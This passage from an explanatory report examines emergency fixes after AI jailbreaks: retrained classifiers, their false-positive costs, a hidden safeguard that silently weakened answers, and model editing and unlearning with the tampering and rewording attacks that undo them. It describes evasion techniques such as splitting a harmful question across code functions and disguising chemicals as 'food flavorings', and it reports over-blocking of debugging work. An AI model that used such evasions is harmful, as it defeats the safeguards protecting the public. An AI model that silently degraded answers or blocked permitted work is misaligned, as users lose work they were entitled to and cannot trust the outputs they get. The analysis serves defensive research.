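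Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Without them, attacks got past the retrained classifier 12% of the time, averaged over seen attacks and variants. With 1,000 generated attempts for each kind of jailbreak, this fell to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the training sets the same size by repeating prompts when they had fewer examples, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, though less consistently. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut successful attacks by about 40%.

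All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. The retrained classifier had the smallest increase, but Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had also used harmless prompts from WildChat to train the classifier. Its refusals could rise more in a live service, which gets requests unlike anything in the training data.

The benchmark also didn't test the new classifier against people trying to get round it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design attacks to exploit it. They also assume that the developer can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, and that no single failure does much damage. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, a patch made after that answer is too late, however fast it is.

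Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test closer to real conditions. The company took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier classifier, and split them by date. It generated variations on the older half and trained a classifier on those. Attacks from the newer half succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

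This is better evidence than the benchmark because people wrote the attacks and the new classifier was tested on later ones. But the people who wrote the newer half were attacking the old classifier, so the test doesn't measure how quickly they would have got round the new one. The new classifier also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably reduce it.

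Anthropic's plan for responding to jailbreaks allowed 1 to 10 days for adjusting a classifier, and weeks to months for attacks that need a new kind of defence. The company expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak took two days to fix, that limit would allow a new one every 10 to 20 days. The estimate assumes that attackers need weeks of help from the model to build a weapon, so a gap of a day or two is of little use to them. It would be much less reassuring if an attack needed only a few answers.

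### What later work found

A classifier loses accuracy if nobody updates it. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. A detector retrained every week missed 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. They needed no new human labels for the retraining because they used the detector's own earlier judgements as labels.

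That shortcut works only while jailbreaks change slowly, and the study left out attackers who try to fool the detector. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second tool for unfamiliar attacks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector overall, but it caught some new kinds that the detector missed. Its higher false positive rate may make it unsuitable for retraining a classifier automatically, but it could flag prompts for human analysts to investigate.

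Ming and colleagues provide the best evidence from a product in use. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little written material. The models that generate Sangfor's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. This could be a common problem for fast classifiers, because attackers can choose a language in which the developer's models write badly.

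The old classifier also made different kinds of errors on different threats. It caught only 43% of the gambling requests, but on role-play prompts it blocked 67% of the harmless ones. A developer that counted only missed attacks would have thought the old classifier handled role-play very well. After retraining, detection was about 98% for both threats, with false positives below 2%.

These results come from people with a stake in the product, and they cover only single requests and single exchanges. The threats included misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which shows that the method can be used to enforce whatever rule its owner writes. Sangfor still has a person confirm each new threat, which takes about two hours a round but makes it harder for attackers to feed the system bad examples.

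Entirely new kinds of attack remain the main weakness. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier against an automated attacker that keeps collecting and recombining strategies. Kinds of attack absent from the training succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker had 50 strategies, and widening the training to 200 strategies reduced this to 26%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which collects new jailbreaks from the web and updates itself, detected 93.9% of attacks across ten known strategies.

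Sometimes more training examples aren't enough because the classifier doesn't read all the text it needs to recognize an attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a harmful question past the input classifier by scattering it through the functions of a computer program. They could also ask the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. The solution was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. In tests by human attackers, this reduced the rate of serious vulnerabilities from about 19 to about 9 per million attempts.

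That was a new design, though, which a developer could not have built over a weekend. The finished system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and people who spent over 1,700 hours attacking it found no universal jailbreak. Those results show how well a classifier can work given time to develop it, so they are a poor guide to how well one will work in its first week.

### Fable 5's replacement classifier

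The best-known emergency classifier on a leading model is the one Anthropic added to Fable 5. Anthropic worked on it with the government during the June suspension and trained it to block the kind of flaw-finding described in Amazon's report.

Training the classifier probably took up very little of the 19-day suspension, since a year earlier Anthropic could create one in under an hour and evaluate it in two hours. Amazon's evidence also needed review, Anthropic had to satisfy the government, and the government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic's timeline doesn't separate these stages. A developer that had to satisfy only itself could presumably have moved faster, but with less outside checking.

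The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. These are good results, but they cover only the reported technique, not all attempts to find software flaws.

A block rate depends on the attempts used to measure it. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of prompts that use the original technique and 80% of prompts that use a variant. If nine in ten attacks use the original, the classifier stops about 97% of attacks. Attackers have good reason to switch once the original stops working, and if nine in ten attacks then use the variant, the block rate falls to about 82%. About six times as many attacks would then get through the same classifier.

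The 80% is an assumption, since Anthropic hasn't given a figure for variants. The earlier experiments suggest that the gap could be large. If the ratio in Peng and colleagues' benchmark applied here, a 1% failure rate on the reported technique would mean 16% on its variants. The actual rate might be lower, because Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise a behaviour, not just particular wording, or higher, because a request to find a flaw can look exactly like a request to fix a bug. Measuring it requires outside tests, which come later in the process.

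It's also unclear how much harm the patch prevented. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which could find the same flaws, so someone repeating Amazon's work would have got much the same help. The new classifier protects people only if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

### What it cost programmers

Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, but it didn't say how many more. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea. Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI developers, ran its benchmarks on Fable 5 in June and again after the model returned. The scores are the share of tasks the model completed on its first attempt.

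| Benchmark | June | After the return | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE (software engineering) | about 65% | 54.8% | about −10 |
| – integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| – observability tasks | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents (professional services) | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Integration tasks involve building software that connects to other services. Observability tasks involve using logs and other records to find out what has gone wrong in a running system. Nearly all the loss was in observability tasks, although log analysis and debugging are on Anthropic's list of benign uses. Fable 5 still came first on APEX-SWE, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

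Two runs can't prove that the classifier caused the drop. Anthropic might have changed something else during the suspension, Mercor might have changed its set-up, and a model doesn't score exactly the same twice. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the observability result. Even with only 100 tasks in that part of the benchmark, chance would produce a gap of more than about 13 points only one time in 20. The two-point drop in integration could easily be chance.

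The pattern of the scores also suggests that the classifier caused the drop. Scores fell on the kind of work that Anthropic had warned about, but not on APEX-Agents. If Anthropic had made the whole model worse, for instance by running it more cheaply, the APEX-Agents score should have fallen too.

The size of the drop is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it does about equally well on observability tasks, and every task the classifier flagged ended with Opus 4.8's usual result, the classifier must have flagged nearly 80% of those tasks. That seems very high for work it isn't meant to block, but a single debugging task can involve dozens of requests. With 50 requests and a 3% chance of a false positive on each, 78% of tasks would be flagged at least once. Opus 4.8 may also be weaker at observability than its overall score suggests, or changing models halfway through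 a task may itself cause failures.

Anthropic could settle the matter by running the same tasks several times with the new classifier on and several times with it off, and counting the fallbacks. An outside tester can't turn the classifier off, but it can record which tasks triggered a fallback and compare their scores with the others. In the next emergency, it would help if developers ran the on-and-off comparison before release, on tasks like the ones they are about to restrict.

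### Why almost every blocked request is harmless

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a false positive rate of only 1% can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. It also blocks about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for every harmful request it stops.

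In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

harmless share of blocked requests = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*].

The table keeps *p* at one in 100,000 and *d* at 99%, and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked, out of 10 million | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless share of blocked requests |
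|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 99 | 98.1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50.3% |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, about 98% of blocked requests would be harmless. For only half of them to be harmless, the false positive rate would have to be as low as the share of requests that are harmful.

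The classifier still stops 99 of the 100 harmful requests. Whether that justifies 100,000 false positives depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false positive costs a user the equivalent of $1 in lost time, stopping each harmful request costs about $1,000. That is worthwhile if one in a thousand harmful requests would lead to a $20 million attack, but expensive if most of them come from curious students. A fallback reduces this cost because users still get an answer.

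Given these figures, a flag is weak evidence against any particular user. If a developer automatically closed accounts after one blocked request, almost all the people it punished would be innocent. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but not against everyone, since a security engineer will trigger the same classifier every day doing ordinary work.

The classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 report blocked about a fifth of a set of hard biology questions, most of which an ordinary user would never ask. A classifier can therefore have a very low false positive rate across all traffic and still frequently interrupt people in a small profession. After an emergency patch, the developer should measure false positives separately for the people who work closest to the blocked subject.

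### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Developers can avoid complaints about false positives by not telling users when a safeguard acts. Anthropic tried this when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Besides the visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, the model had a safeguard against requests to help develop leading AI models. When the safeguard detected such a request, the service weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

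AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that its critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that safety talk was a cover for monopoly.

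By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and customers using the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard mainly for speed. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release it quickly with very few false positives. When the company made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might therefore see more false positives.

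Hiding the safeguard may keep attackers from realising that they triggered it and should try again. But it also makes each false positive much worse. A programmer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it, and may spend days looking for a mistake that the service introduced. At 0.03%, about 3,000 requests in every 10 million would get a weakened answer. Nobody could tell which ones, so people had reason to doubt the other answers too.

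This wasn't an emergency patch, but a developer in an emergency will also be tempted to hide the fallback from users, and will have a better excuse. It should still tell users when it has blocked a request. If it needs to keep attackers from learning exactly how a new classifier works, it can give only a general reason. A visible fallback harms honest users far less than a hidden one.

### The argument over the safety margin

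The visible classifiers had critics too. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report in June, criticised them in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Her main complaint is that defenders spend all day on routine coding and debugging, and when the classifier sends that work to a weaker model, organisations fix their flaws more slowly. Most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they can't avoid the restriction. Attackers can use open-weight and foreign models that have no such classifier.

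Moussouris compares this with the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and web services then shipped with weak encryption, which criminals exploited. She also worries that other American developers will add oversensitive safeguards to avoid an order like the one against Fable 5. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and waste computing power.

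Anthropic accepts that blocked debugging requests are mistakes, but defends them as the result of a deliberate safety margin, which it says also makes jailbreaks less effective. Many jailbreaks make a request look only slightly safer than it is, so an attacker who gets past the classifier usually gets only material from the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind. It also says it needed the wide margin to give the public the rest of the model's abilities.

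This is a good argument for having a margin, but it doesn't settle how wide the margin should be. A margin gives little protection against a jailbreak that makes an attack look like ordinary debugging, because such a request would pass however wide the margin was. Widening the margin also blocks more harmless work, which is much more common than attacks. Judging the right width would require knowing how many real attacks the extra width stopped and how many flaws went unfixed because of it. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has published these figures.

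Mercor's results support Moussouris on the classifier's drawbacks, at least for diagnosing faults in running systems. Her comparison with encryption is less convincing, because weak encryption left everybody exposed, whereas a programmer whose request is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and can also use a competitor's model. Her point that attackers have alternatives is right for the flaws in Amazon's report, which several other models could find. It is weaker for the abilities that only a Mythos-class model has, which were the reason for the margin.

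A wide margin is easiest to justify in the first days after a discovery, when the developer doesn't know which variants will work and false positives inconvenience users for a few days. The justification weakens as the developer learns more, so a developer that widens the margin should set a date for narrowing it at the same time. The date can't be too early, because tuning a classifier to reduce both false positives and false negatives takes time and repeated attempts, as Anthropic notes in explaining its biology safeguards.

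Even a well-tuned classifier leaves the dangerous skill in the model, so anyone who gets past the classifier can use the skill at full strength. It also doesn't stop people who run the weights themselves. The developer has to change the weights to remove the skill.

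## Editing the model's weights in a hurry

An AI developer can change a model's weights within hours by training it to refuse more requests, editing a single fact it has learned, or making it unlearn a whole subject. Retraining the model on data without the dangerous material would be more thorough, but far too slow for an emergency.

A quick change may remove a capability or only hide it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal for facts. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) If a model has really lost the answer, its weights should look just as they would have if the right answer had been 1949, apart from random variation in training. If *Y* is the right answer, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after the change, then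 removal means

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much anyone could learn about *Y* by studying the weights. If *I* is above zero, the answer is still in there, and somebody may find a way to get it out.

### Refusal training

For a short round of refusal training, staff pair dangerous requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers, then train the model to make these responses more likely. They include the harmless requests so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. They can reuse the examples they generated for a classifier.

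Training a model to prefer safe answers mostly hides a dangerous capability. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes earlier work on toxic language that compared a model's internals before and after it learned to prefer polite answers. The components that produce toxic text were largely still there, and small changes elsewhere let the model bypass them. Other studies the paper cites found that such training greatly changes a model's internal signal for refusing but barely changes the parts that store facts.

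*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a method with the same limitation, although it is called unlearning. The method cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, by 91.4%, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing, and that an attacker who had narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model which one was right.

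If the emergency began with a jailbreak, a classifier is usually a better first choice than further training. Training may block the reported prompts but miss variants. Both can wrongly block harmless requests, but developers can adjust a classifier's threshold afterwards, while undoing the training means reloading the old weights.

### Editing one fact

The best-known method of model editing is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. To find where the model recalls a fact, they first gave it a prompt about the location of the Space Needle and scrambled the name until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored its internal values one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The important ones were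 in the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the last part of the name.

ROME treats one of these layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key, goes in. The layer multiplies it by a grid of weights, *W*, and out comes another list, called the value, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", ROME replaces *W* with

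*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

- *k*∗ is the key for the Space Needle, averaged over several texts that end with its name.
- *v*∗ is a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". ROME searches for one that changes the model's general description of the Space Needle as little as possible.
- *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it once, from Wikipedia.
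- Λ is the gap between the value they want, *v*∗, and the value the old weights return, *Wk*∗, divided by a single number that sets the scale.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*∗ gives *Wk*∗ + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗), which is *v*∗, so the layer now returns the new value. For any other key *k*, the output moves by the same gap multiplied by

*s*(*k*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

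This share is 1 for the Space Needle itself and close to 0 for a subject whose key has nothing in common with the Space Needle's. If another Seattle landmark had a similar key and a share of 0.2, it would get a fifth of the push towards Paris. The formula keeps this spillover small across ordinary text as a whole, but it can't prevent it for subjects with similar keys.

A rank-one edit changes a weight matrix by adding one column multiplied by one row. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix has more than 10 million entries, but about 8,000 numbers determine the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that someone who has the weights can use this regularity to work out which layer the developer edited, and the edited weights can also reveal what kind of fact the developer changed. Publishing an edited model might therefore help attackers find the edit.

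In one test of ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer after 99.8% of edits. But ROME changes one fact at a time, and in one direction only. For example, an edit to the Space Needle's location doesn't change what the model says when someone asks for landmarks in Seattle.

### Trying to recover a deleted fact

An edit can also replace a true answer with a meaningless one, which looks like deletion. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, did this for several hundred facts that GPT-J, an open-weight model, could state correctly. By the usual measures the edits worked, making over 90% of the intended change and lowering accuracy on random other facts by less than one point.

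Patil and colleagues then counted a fact as recovered if the right answer was among 20 guesses drawn from the model. They recovered 38% of the facts by looking at the model's internal values, because traces of the answer still appeared in the middle layers before disappearing at the end. Rewording the original question, which required no access to those values, recovered 29%. The highest recovery rate, 89%, came from a different set of questions and from MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers.

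Whether 20 guesses is a fair allowance depends on how quickly an attacker can check them. Someone trying passwords can test 20 in seconds, but someone growing a virus might need weeks to test each guess. Some of the answers may also have been easy to guess, so the figures could overstate what was left in the weights.

When Patil and colleagues also deleted the traces from the middle layers, recovery through the model's internals fell from 38% to 2.4%. Rewording the question still worked 28% of the time. Including reworded questions in the edit helped only when they edited much more aggressively, and accuracy on neighbouring facts then fell by nearly 28 points.

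Even the ordinary edits did some damage to other knowledge. Deleting one fact with ROME lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by between 4 and 9 points, depending on whether the edit substituted a meaningless answer or only made the true one less likely. Accuracy on random facts fell by about half a point. If that loss added up, 50 deletions would lower accuracy on random facts by more than 25 points, and a dangerous subject contains far more than 50 facts. Real losses may grow more slowly or more quickly, since successive edits change the same weights and can interfere with one another. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traces the decline to edits that distort how a model represents other, related things.

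These models are tiny by current standards, and there is little newer evidence. *CounterMoral* (2026), which covers editing moral judgements instead of facts, still used GPT-2 XL for its main experiments. A method from 2022 may not work as well on a model like Claude Fable 5.

### Unlearning a whole subject

Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject rather than a list of facts. The standard test is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Random guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without giving it away.

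Li and colleagues also proposed the method that became known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It uses two collections of text, one on the dangerous subject (the forget data) and one on ordinary matters (the retain data). Further training then reduces a quantity called the loss, which has two parts. As Atil and colleagues write it,

*L* = *L*_F + *α* · *L*_R

*L*_F = average over the forget data of Σ ‖*M*_updated(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

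*L*_R = average over the retain data of Σ ‖*M*_updated(*t*) − *M*_frozen(*t*)‖²

Here *t* is a token, and each sum runs over the tokens in a text. *M*_updated(*t*) is the list of numbers that the model in training computes for that token at one chosen layer, and *M*_frozen(*t*) is the same list from an untouched copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push along it, and *α* sets how much importance to give to preserving the rest of the model relative to disrupting the dangerous subject.

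To reduce *L*_F, the model has to produce something close to noise whenever it reads about the dangerous subject, which gives the later layers little usable information. It also has to process everything else as before to reduce *L*_R. Neither formula requires removing the facts from the weights.

Li and colleagues first tested a version called CUT, which pushed the model's internal values from those of an "expert" towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. CUT changed only three layers, so it took little enough computation to run on Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. Yi-34B's score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on biology and from 45.8% to 29.2% on hacking. On MMLU, a general set of exam questions, it fell from 72.9% to 69.0%.

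The result also seemed hard to reverse. An automated search for a jailbreak succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The trial used one question from each subject, though, and a model that outputs gibberish may still contain the knowledge.

The losses were concentrated in subjects closely related to the dangerous ones. Zephyr-7B, a smaller model, kept most of its ability in college biology and computer science but lost much of it in introductory virology and computer security. A doctor or a system administrator would notice the loss, even though the average score hardly moved. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

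### How much comes back

To test whether unlearning had removed facts from a model, Deeb and Roger let an attacker retrain it on some of them. They chose facts that are no help in guessing each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned them all from Llama 3 8B. The attacker then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, and Deeb and Roger tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't have taught the model those answers, so any that returned must have still been in the weights.

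For knowledge from the model's original training, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the accuracy after every unlearning method they tested, including RMU. That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 75% and the retrained one 66%, the ratio would be 88%, but the retrained model would have recovered 41 of the 50 points above the 25% guessing level, or 82%. Either figure is a poor result for unlearning. Much of the knowledge returned even after they had applied RMU so strongly that the model could only guess at questions on other subjects.

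Two of the methods did much better on made-up birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model, where less than 35% came back. Tests that use newly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared what an attacker can recover by prompting a model with what they can recover by altering it. They made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, added one version published by other researchers, and tried 11 attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or internal values. The table gives scores, in percent, for the original model and the best versions from four of the methods.

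| Version | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |

RMU lowered the model's score by 44 points. The best prompt attack restored 8 of those points, and the best tampering attack restored 31. With ELM, tampering restored all the lost points. A very short round of further training undid most methods, and a single step sometimes restored more than 25 points. TAR, designed to resist tampering, held up much better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

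Che and colleagues ran the same kind of test on models that others had trained to refuse harmful requests, and tampering defeated all of those too.

A developer can use this weakness by retraining a copy of its patched model to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might bring out. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of harmful retraining recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When AISI tried its own private prompt attack, this held for 60 of the 65. The evidence comes from one small model, so the estimate may be less reliable for a large one.

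### Results from 2026

Later work has extended unlearning to larger models and done less damage to their other abilities. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) applied a method called PINT to Llama-3-70B. The model's score on the hacking questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. This is a much better tradeoff than CUT achieved on Yi-34B. But those scores measure the model's answers to direct questions, and the models in the Che study looked nearly as good by that measure before anyone tampered with them. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, is also much weaker than the hosted models that would cause an emergency now.

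*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes LOCUS, a method that finds the parts of a model that contribute most to a dangerous capability and changes only those. On three models with up to 8 billion weights, LOCUS consistently slowed recovery of the capability, although strong enough retraining still brought part of it back. Slower recovery may be worth having in a temporary fix.

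The older methods also don't transfer reliably to new models. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained general knowledge into a single score between 0 and 1. RMU raised it from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but left it at 0.29 on Llama3.1-8B and 0.30 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than doing nothing. Their own method improved the score on three of four models but reduced it to zero on Llama3.1-8B, probably because it ruined the model's general knowledge. When they used a similar approach on toxic language, *α* ended up at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another of about the same size. A developer with only a day can't count on finding the right setting for a model on which nobody has tried unlearning.

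Removing dangerous knowledge also still damages what a model knows about neighbouring subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves dangerous knowledge into separate parts of a model that the developer can then remove. On Gemma 4, a recent open-weight model from Google, both this method and RMU largely spared general ability but left the model at about 60% on subjects close to the biology they had removed.

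*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests ways to stop models from using outdated programming commands without affecting the current commands that replaced them. One method cut Qwen2.5-Coder's score for outdated commands from 33.9% to almost zero, but also cut its score for current commands from 20% to almost zero. Another cut the outdated score to about 5% and raised the current one to nearly 36%. The damage therefore depends heavily on the method, and a developer that checked only whether the outdated commands were gone would have picked the more damaging one. *PreUnlearn* (2026) studies whether developers can predict such damage before changing the model, which would be especially useful in an emergency.

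### Why skills are harder than facts

To change where a model says the Space Needle is, an engineer can specify the subject, the old answer and the new one, then check whether the model gives the new one. The ability to find software flaws can't be specified this way. To find a flaw, a model reads the code, traces data through it, considers unusual inputs and identifies where the program would go wrong, and it does the same when fixing an ordinary bug. ROME would have no single key to look up, and RMU would need forget data that differs from the retain data, even though both would consist largely of code.

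Multiple-choice questions don't measure a skill such as hacking well. A model could score 25% on questions about hacking tools and still find flaws in a program it had never seen, by reasoning from general knowledge of how programs work. Li and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't prove that a model can combine its knowledge into an attack. Deeb and Roger say their test can't cover a skill such as coding, because they can't divide the skill into independent pieces and hold some back.

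Das and Roy, however, found that the effects of each dangerous capability they studied were concentrated in a limited set of components, and that removing one capability interfered little with the others. If the same were true of flaw-finding in a large model, a precise change might be possible. But they used the WMDP questions, which mostly test knowledge, and separating biology from hacking is much easier than separating hacking from debugging.

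Removing a fact also does less to limit a model that can search the web, because the model can look the fact up and then apply skills that the developer left intact. Unlearning is therefore more promising for removing specialised knowledge that is hard to find, such as unpublished details of a laboratory method, than for limiting a hacking agent with internet access.

### When hiding the capability may be enough

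The tampering results don't rule out quick edits to a hosted model, because its users can't tamper with it. For them, the relevant column in the table is the one for prompt attacks, where the best version regained only 2 of the 44 points it had lost. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to access, but they prefer removing it because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

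An edit can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. Suppose a classifier lets through 1% of harmful requests, and the edited model, without the classifier, would give useful help with 20% of them. If the two failures were independent, 0.2% of harmful requests would succeed. They probably aren't independent, since the same rewording might get past both, but an edit could still reduce the harm from the classifier's mistakes while the developer works on a better fix.

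Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model for their own use, which gives an attacker much of what they need to undo the edit. A developer relying on an edit should turn off fine-tuning for that model. If the weights are stolen or published, the edit no longer offers any protection.

The developer can also undo its own patch by accident. Companies often compress models by storing each weight less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight. The edits may be too small to survive rounding. If compression rounds weights to the nearest tenth, for example, an edit that moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears. The attacks in the Che study included other steps that a developer might take for ordinary reasons, such as removing less important weights or training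 further on Wikipedia text. The developer therefore has to test the compressed version that users will get, and test again after every update.

Prompts alone may recover more than the 2025 results suggest. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but did much worse when researchers changed the questions and chose their prompts strategically. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, not an average, but they reached it with the kind of access that any customer has. Together with the 29% that Patil and colleagues recovered by rewording questions, this result suggests that an edit is too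 weak to be the only safeguard over a serious capability, even for a few days.

An edit to shared weights would also affect partners with trusted access. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to most people and the original to approved users such as security professionals and virologists. That would work, but the developer would have to run and maintain two sets of weights.

No developer appears to have reported using model editing or unlearning as an emergency patch on a released model. The nearest case is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the model's hacking abilities, but it did this during training, not after release, and still added safeguards around the model. In 2026 OpenAI gave its long-running internal model extra training in response to real incidents, but it had already paused access and had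 no outside users waiting.

Developers seem right to be cautious about editing a model's weights in a hurry. An edit produces a new model that could have faults anywhere, so the developer has to repeat its tests of general ability, safety and skills related to the edited one before anyone can use the model.

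## Testing whether the patch works

A rushed patch can leave the attack open, block legitimate users, or both. A new classifier, a rollback and an edit to the weights need much the same tests, but an edit needs the most because it may have changed any of the model's behavior.

### The tests in order

Staff start by running the exact prompts from the reported attack on the unpatched service, to confirm that they still work there, and then on the patched one. Without the unpatched run, a mistake in the test set-up could look like a successful patch. Staff have to run each prompt many times because a model's answers can vary.

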